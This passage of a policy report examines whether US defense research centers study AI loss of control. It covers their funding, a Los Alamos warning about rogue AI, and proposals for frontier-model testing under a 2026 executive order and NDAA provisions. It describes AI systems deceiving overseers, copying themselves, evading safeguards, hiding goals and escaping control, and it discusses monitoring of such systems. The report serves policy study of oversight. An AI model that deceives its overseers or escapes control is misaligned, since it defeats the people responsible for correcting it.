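The approval rule probably helps explain why so much of the centers' work stays close to military testing. The rules let a sponsor keep a center from studying loss of control but don't require it to, and defense sponsors have paid for work close to that subject. The Department of Defense funded the SEI's hazard analysis of a language model, and an Air Force program sponsored Lincoln's review of military uses of such models.

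### Who paid for RAND's work

RAND did much of its work on loss of control outside its defense FFRDCs. Smith and colleagues say RAND initiated the robot insurgency exercises itself and paid for them with operating income and gifts. Those who gave or recommended the gifts included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. Vermeer lists nearly the same sources for his paper on countering a rogue AI. RAND's page for the report by Somani and colleagues lists no funder, so it is unclear whether gifts paid for that one too.

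RAND's example therefore shows that an organization can both run defense FFRDCs and study loss of control, but not that a defense sponsor would pay for the study. Gallo notes that the rule against competing with the private sector for federal research contracts doesn't apply to an FFRDC's parent organization. So IDA, CNA, MIT and Carnegie Mellon could also seek private money and do such work outside their centers. MIT researchers have already helped lead FLARE-AI, the system for reporting AI flaws, without Lincoln Laboratory's involvement.

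Gifts are a substantial part of RAND's income. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025. Contributions and foundations supplied $91.4 million, or about 19 percent. The Army, the Air Force, and a category that combines the Office of the Secretary with other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million, or about 39 percent. The gifts cover many subjects besides AI, but RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, a description that fits loss of control well.

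Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has described four gifts to RAND totaling $24.5 million, all for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The largest, $10.5 million, went to technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a fund for research on emerging technology. Another, $5.5 million, also supported training and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists the most recent gift, $2.5 million.

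The remaining $6 million has the clearest connection to this subject. Matheny gave it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. The center housed RAND's AGI initiative in September 2025, when the initiative published papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but nothing shows how much of the $6 million went to work on loss of control.

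The four gifts together equal about a tenth of what IDA's main center spent in one year. A few million dollars might pay for exercises and planning studies, but large experiments on frontier models would probably cost more.

RAND says that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Donors can still affect which questions its researchers have time to study, just as a defense sponsor can. The funder made its gifts through a program on risks from advanced AI, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, divided up the money. He had worked on technology and security in the White House and at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. RAND's record may therefore partly reflect his leadership, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the money.

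### Who pays the civilian groups

Foundations also pay for much of the civilian work. Coefficient Giving supported CNAS's *Off Target*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, paid for *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists' global risk team.

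These funders chose to support work on AI's dangers, so their grantees naturally publish on the subject. The funding affects which questions grantees study more than how well they answer them, and the same standard should apply to a foundation's grantee and a Pentagon contractor. A grantee may be slow to conclude that rogue AI is a minor problem, and a contractor may be slow to conclude that its sponsor is buying AI too quickly.

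But a government that wants direct tests of dangerous behavior can pay for them with public money, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute.

### A warning from Los Alamos

Los Alamos is an FFRDC whose researchers have written about loss of control, which counts against the view that FFRDC status is the main obstacle to such work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote that a rogue AI outside human control could pose "state-level threats to the United States". They cited research in which models deceived their overseers, out-argued people and showed some ability to copy themselves. They argued that a system combining these abilities at scale would be a new kind of adversary, and that defense planning overlooks this threat because it assumes adversaries are human.

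Their main example is deterrence, which works only if an adversary notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior. Economic sanctions and legal liability might have no effect on an AI system that could find its own computing power. Even military force might do little against a system that had already copied itself widely.

Generous and colleagues propose close monitoring, including an isolated computer on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also propose better secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, and dedicated teams with resources already in place in case a system escapes. These proposals are closer to RAND's emergency planning than to anything the four defense centers have published.

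The paper is a short argument rather than an experiment. Most of it concerns how rivals could use AI to speed up weapons research, and only two brief sections cover rogue AI. The researchers call an uncontrollable AI a possibility that matters "even if unlikely in the near term". They also recommend new computing facilities and a new organization at national laboratories like their own, which gives them an interest in describing the threat as urgent.

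Two Los Alamos offices, the National Security AI Office and the Center for National Security and International Studies, paid for the work. Generous works in one and Cook in the other. The paper lists no outside donor, so the work apparently didn't need private philanthropy. The money probably came originally from the government, but it is unclear whether the Department of Energy asked for the paper or the two offices had funds to spend on it.

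The researchers say they wrote because national security leaders, in dozens of conversations, kept asking how to preserve security as AI becomes more powerful. At least some officials were therefore interested in the broader question in 2025, even if few had commissioned public research on rogue AI.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by CNAS. An official who agrees with that would probably rather fund a study on speeding up AI adoption than one that might delay it. IDA, for example, already advises agencies on how to adopt AI faster.

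The strategy can't explain the centers' earlier choices, though. CNA had its own reasons for setting aside the risks of general AI in 2019, as did the SEI for playing down the risk from misaligned systems four months before the strategy came out.

But the government has also made research on steerability and controllability a priority, in NSPM-11. If the centers start publishing on those subjects in the next few years, that would be good evidence that they had been waiting for a sponsor to ask.

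Cuts to testing may also matter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the department had halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. Khlaaf saw the cut as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster without the rigorous checks it had used since the 1980s.

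She was commenting on four contracts that the Pentagon's AI office had awarded for frontier models. She said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the contracts seemed to allow, and that the models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military uses. She accepted that some experiments and research projects might not need such tests.

The cut's effect on IDA's work is unclear. A smaller office might commission fewer studies, or it might rely more on outside analysts because it has fewer of its own. But the cut doesn't explain why IDA's earlier work went no further. It came in 2025, well after most of IDA's public research on autonomous systems, and IDA's closest paper to loss of control was for a different customer, the office for developmental testing.

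A lack of interest among Pentagon sponsors could explain why the centers' work differs, since RAND used other money and Los Alamos has a different sponsor. But no public document found for this report shows a defense sponsor refusing a proposal to study loss of control, or a center deciding not to make one, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### What silence can show

Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test. FFRDCs must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors but not to the public, while RAND says it is committed to publishing its findings openly. RAND and IDA could therefore do the same amount of research and have very different public records.

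Finding no public report is stronger evidence that a center hasn't studied loss of control if the center usually publishes its work. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a center has studied it. If the center would have released a report that outsiders could find 90 percent of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it would have released one only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 44 percent.

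How much any of the four centers studies these risks is unknown. CNA restricts some of its AI reports to officials with credentials, and Lincoln discusses some of its work only in closed sessions. The SEI has written openly about misaligned systems, so a lack of public work on testing them is probably stronger evidence that it does none than it would be for CNA or Lincoln. The searches also had gaps, which further weakens any conclusion drawn from a lack of public work.

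Researchers at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, have published a general warning about rogue AI, so IDA or CNA could probably publish one too. A study showing how a particular model evades a particular military monitor would be much harder to release. Secrecy could therefore easily hide tests, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of any public discussion.

The centers may also have a good reason to say little publicly about loss of control in particular. Generous and colleagues object to developers training AI on public descriptions of how defenders detect malicious behavior, and compare it to giving an adversary the country's war plans. CNAS adds that examples of misaligned AI in training data, including researchers' own discussions of it, seem to contribute to misalignment. A center that took these concerns seriously might do more work on loss of control and publish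 less of it, but there is no direct evidence that any of the four has done so.

### Access to frontier models and experts

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that the defense world had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. This has changed at least partly. NSPM-11 calls for broad access, and IDA already uses frontier models.

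An analyst with an ordinary account can give a model tasks and record what it does, but looking for a hidden goal may also require the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity or records of its training. Anthropic and OpenAI have used such evidence to study their own models. Nothing public shows that the four centers have such access.

RAND runs an initiative called Canary with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to assess the risks of frontier AI and do biosecurity research. RAND says donors support much of the research at the center that runs Canary. Gifts may therefore help with access indirectly, by paying for staff and partnerships before a government customer wants them.

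Relations between the Pentagon and AI companies could make it harder for defense centers to get access to the companies' models. CNAS says the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 came partly from different views of how to handle reliability and alignment. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to show its model's weaknesses to a center that works for the Pentagon. It might also welcome a technically serious partner. There is little evidence for either possibility.

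Players in RAND's exercises pointed out that most AI talent is in private companies. FFRDCs can compete for experts better than agencies can, because many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to them, but they probably can't match a frontier developer's salaries. The four centers do have some relevant staff. IDA offers interpretability analysis, and SEI researchers know the literature on AI control.

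A lack of access could explain why the centers haven't published tests of the newest closed models, but it does not explain the lack of planning studies. RAND's exercises needed a scenario and experienced participants, and the Los Alamos paper relied on other people's published experiments. Researchers can also train and examine open-weight models without a developer's permission, and Lincoln has assessed some of these models.

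### Freedom to choose a subject

The clearest similarity between RAND and Los Alamos is that both had money that people inside the organization could direct. RAND's came from donors and operating income, and Los Alamos's came from two of the laboratory's own offices. As an explanation, this fits both cases better than gifts alone, since Los Alamos acknowledged none, and better than FFRDC status alone, since Los Alamos is itself an FFRDC. It also fits the rule that a defense sponsor must approve a center's contract work, because a researcher with other funds doesn't have to persuade a sponsor that the question is worth asking.

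The evidence for this explanation is thin. It compares the four centers only with two organizations that did publish, and the centers may have discretionary money too. If they do, money alone doesn't explain the difference, and the interests of leaders and staff matter more. Matheny chose where RAND's gifts went, and at Los Alamos the people who wrote the warning worked in the offices that paid for it. A useful test would be to compare the proposals that researchers at the four centers have made for internal funds with the ones their managers accepted. If nobody had proposed a study of loss of control, the sponsors would not be to blame for the lack of one.

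Even discretionary money might not be enough to change a center's direction. Generous and colleagues describe structural, cultural and policy barriers that keep the national laboratories working in old ways. They want a separate organization inside the laboratories that is shielded from those barriers but close to the laboratories' missions. Their own laboratory already had an office for AI in national security when they proposed this.

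## Whether the centers should evaluate frontier models

If the Department of Defense assigned a center research on frontier models, the center would no longer have to find a sponsor for it. A policy memo from October 2026 proposes assigning this work to IDA, Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI. Some people would instead rely on independent evaluators and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centers could also leave the evaluation of new models to others and keep testing the systems the military already uses.

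### Executive Order 14409

The memo would change a testing process that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

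Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early, partly to better protect critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing these partners, and it does not authorize mandatory licensing of models.

A benchmark for hacking skill doesn't show whether a model would use that skill against its operators' wishes, but the skill matters for loss of control because it could help a model copy itself to computers its operators can't reach. The order never mentions misalignment or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into AI systems, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

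### The proposal to use the centers

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes that the Department of Defense designate FFRDCs to test models against classified benchmarks. It names Lincoln Laboratory, the SEI, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, but not CNA.

Liu objects that the NSA helps write the benchmarks and then decides which models meet them, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. A developer loses time and money if the NSA wrongly designates its model, and a dangerous model may reach the public without safeguards if the agency misses it. Developers can't see the benchmarks or check that the NSA applies them equally to their rivals, so they have less reason to volunteer.

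FFRDCs already have the clearances and secure facilities for this work, and the four that Liu names have experience with classified cyber and machine-learning projects. The SEI also helped the department create its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. Sponsoring agreements restrict the centers' outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test.

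Under the plan, a developer would volunteer a model and the department would issue a task order to a center. The center would test the model on isolated computers, keep full logs, and report whether the model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it, or produced inconclusive results. The NSA director would still make the decision. Liu takes this division of labor from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

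Liu suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centers would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff years to evaluate 15 to 30 models annually, though Liu calls the estimate "very general and hypothetical". Even the upper figure is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff years that Congress currently allows the department to buy from its FFRDCs. The testing itself would take roughly one staff year per model, so a center would need about a dozen people working full time to finish in 30 days.

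Separating the people who test from the people who decide is sensible, but IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, one of the proposed testers, is a poor choice. It does its research for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor's work. Lincoln and the SEI have other sponsors and would be more independent, although those sponsors, like the NSA, belong to the Department of Defense. Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but argues, probably rightly, that they would still improve on the present arrangement.

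Liu suggests testing models' hacking skill and whether their safeguards withstand repeated jailbreaks. The plan would not in itself lead any center to study loss of control, but the centers could use the same secure computers, model access and logs to test for hidden goals if the agencies asked them to.

### The case for civilian evaluators

CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The law firm DWT (2026) says assessments under the executive order may build on this work. NIST has also announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

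Several people want more openness or outside scrutiny than the order provides. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, finds gaps in the order's transparency and accountability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies. A proposed law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their red-team benchmarks classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. None of these proposals is known to address the four centers, so reading them as support for using civilian evaluators instead of the centers is an inference.

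The best argument for independent evaluators is their experience. Much of the public evidence on misaligned behavior comes from developers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. This argument is weaker for CAISI, since its agreements focus on dangerous capabilities rather than hidden goals. Civilian evaluators can also publish more of their findings, whereas the centers' reports would be classified under Liu's plan.

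Liu argues that CAISI has too little money and staff to test enough models within 30 days, and that the national security agencies are unlikely to hand their classified process to a public-facing organization. The first point is a weak reason to prefer the centers, because they would also need new money, which Congress could give to CAISI instead. The second is more serious, though NIST already has a consulting role in designing the classified process, so its staff are not complete outsiders.

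### The case for staying with military systems

Nobody appears to have argued in print that the centers should not evaluate frontier models. Readers have to infer the case against evaluating them from the work of people who want better military testing.

In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen, who also worked on the nuclear decision benchmark, and Yasir Atalan counted the studies in a large preprint archive that benchmark language models. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. General benchmarks therefore show little about how a model would help a staff plan a campaign while an enemy is trying to deceive it.

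Jensen and Atalan want the military to test models as it would test junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. They propose "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. They also propose tests in wargames and other settings where information is incomplete or wrong. They don't discuss the four centers, but these methods are close to what CNA and IDA already do.

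It is easy to read too much into the 2 percent figure. A search of public preprints misses classified and unpublished tests, which are probably more common in defense than elsewhere. Two percent of 8,208 is also about 160 studies, which might be enough if they covered the right subjects. The authors were announcing their own benchmarking project, so they had an interest in showing a gap. Their complaint about subject matter is more persuasive than the percentage.

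Two other arguments favor a narrower role. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety thresholds make sense only for a particular use, and the centers know military uses well. The rule against competing with private companies matters less for tests that require classified data.

However, a frontier model can now be part of a military system. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A center that tested only systems in service would therefore still have to test frontier models, but only after the military had chosen them.

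### What Congress has required

Three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, are relevant to who should do this testing.

Section 1533 requires the department to set up a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The department must then assess every "major" AI system (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). A major system has at least 500 users a year, is connected to important information systems, and supports military or administrative work. Systems used only for research or testing don't count.

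This section fits the third answer best, because it concerns systems in service. It also supports the second, because the framework must include procedures for using other executive agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's. The law doesn't name an FFRDC, but the section doesn't prevent the department from hiring one to run the tests.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the 500-user limit could exclude powerful systems that only a few people use for very consequential work. One example might be a model that helps a small cell plan cyber operations. They also note that Congress set no minimum performance standard.

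Section 1535 comes closer to addressing loss of control. It creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must consider how well commanders could maintain oversight and whether people could override the AI. The secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers", which might include Lincoln or the SEI, though the law doesn't specify this. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, so it may need outside analysts.

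Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", including methods for judging trustworthiness, as quoted in Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The section applies only to the intelligence community, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. It could still affect IDA's work for the NSA, which is an intelligence agency.

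The two defense sections have these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Establish the committee on advanced AI |
| June 1, 2026 | Establish the model assessment team |
| January 31, 2027 | Send Congress the committee's report and publish the unclassified part |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems |

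### What had happened by late 2026

Very little of this work is public. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the department had established the advanced AI committee, but the committee may exist because the department doesn't have to announce it. It is also unclear whether the assessment team met its June deadline.

The White House finished the executive order's testing framework by the August 1 deadline but did not reveal its contents, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing and that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using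 AI framework* (2026).

No public document found for this report gives any of the four centers a role in this process. The order and the two defense sections don't mention them. But because the framework is secret, a center could already be helping the NSA without outsiders knowing.

On September 29, the administration also announced a further executive order and an accord with AI companies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Clayton's task force set up committees and a study of risks at its first meeting in October. If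 companies end up writing the standards, an outside tester with no financial tie to them would become more valuable.

### What the next authorization act may add

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act for fiscal year 2027. No final text was found, so the act's contents could still change.

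Early versions covered reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, large-scale use of AI agents, and policy on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A House Armed Services Committee draft would create a register of test facilities that the military could use, including academic and nonprofit ones, and Lincoln's laboratories might qualify. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would revise the law on the department's joint AI research and development, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it. No known provision gives any of the four centers a new role in testing frontier models.

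A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand could give defense testers useful evidence. Vincent reports that it would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about models that had evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. The companies would have to report newly discovered worrying conduct within seven days of finding it to be material. Because developers would be reporting on their own models, someone would still need to check the reports, and the centers could do that.

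### A sponsor that wants speed

A center can be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which approves its work and wants to adopt AI quickly. In June 2026, the president gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models faster. That deadline passed in early October, about eight months before the Pentagon must finish its framework for assessing models.

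How much this matters depends on the task. If a center finds that a model exceeds the order's cyber threshold, the government may get to examine the model early, which the NSA seems to want. Pressure for a lower score would more likely come from developers, who can't pay the center. In an acceptance test, by contrast, a bad result delays a model that the sponsor wants to use. The centers are therefore better protected from such pressure in the role Liu proposes than they would be judging whether a model was safe enough for the Pentagon.

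The department could reduce this pressure by setting acceptable failure rates before testing starts, as Apollo recommends. It could also send the full results to the congressional defense committees. Neither step would require the centers to change sponsors.

### Access and expertise

Liu proposes that developers give their models directly to the centers under confidentiality rules. The executive order could solve part of the access problem, but participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gaps may remain if major developers decline. Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon continues, was not among the eight companies in the May agreements. The order also doesn't specify access to a model's internal activity or training records.

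Expertise is the harder problem. None of the four centers appears to have published a test of whether a frontier model hides its goals, though IDA and the SEI have some relevant staff. Liu's staffing estimate covers testers, secure equipment and report writing, but no alignment researchers. The shortage extends to the Pentagon, whose office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Even a very good test may not affect what the department buys if few people there understand the results.

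Partnerships would probably work better than asking the centers to build this expertise alone. Apollo or a similar group could design tests for hidden goals, and CAISI could run them on a model before release. Lincoln or the SEI could then repeat them inside a military system, using that system's real permissions and classified data. Section 1533 allows this, and RAND already works with METR in a similar way.

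Even this arrangement could miss a dangerous model that its developer never plans to sell, such as the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The order's 30-day access period comes before a release, and section 1533 covers only systems the department uses.
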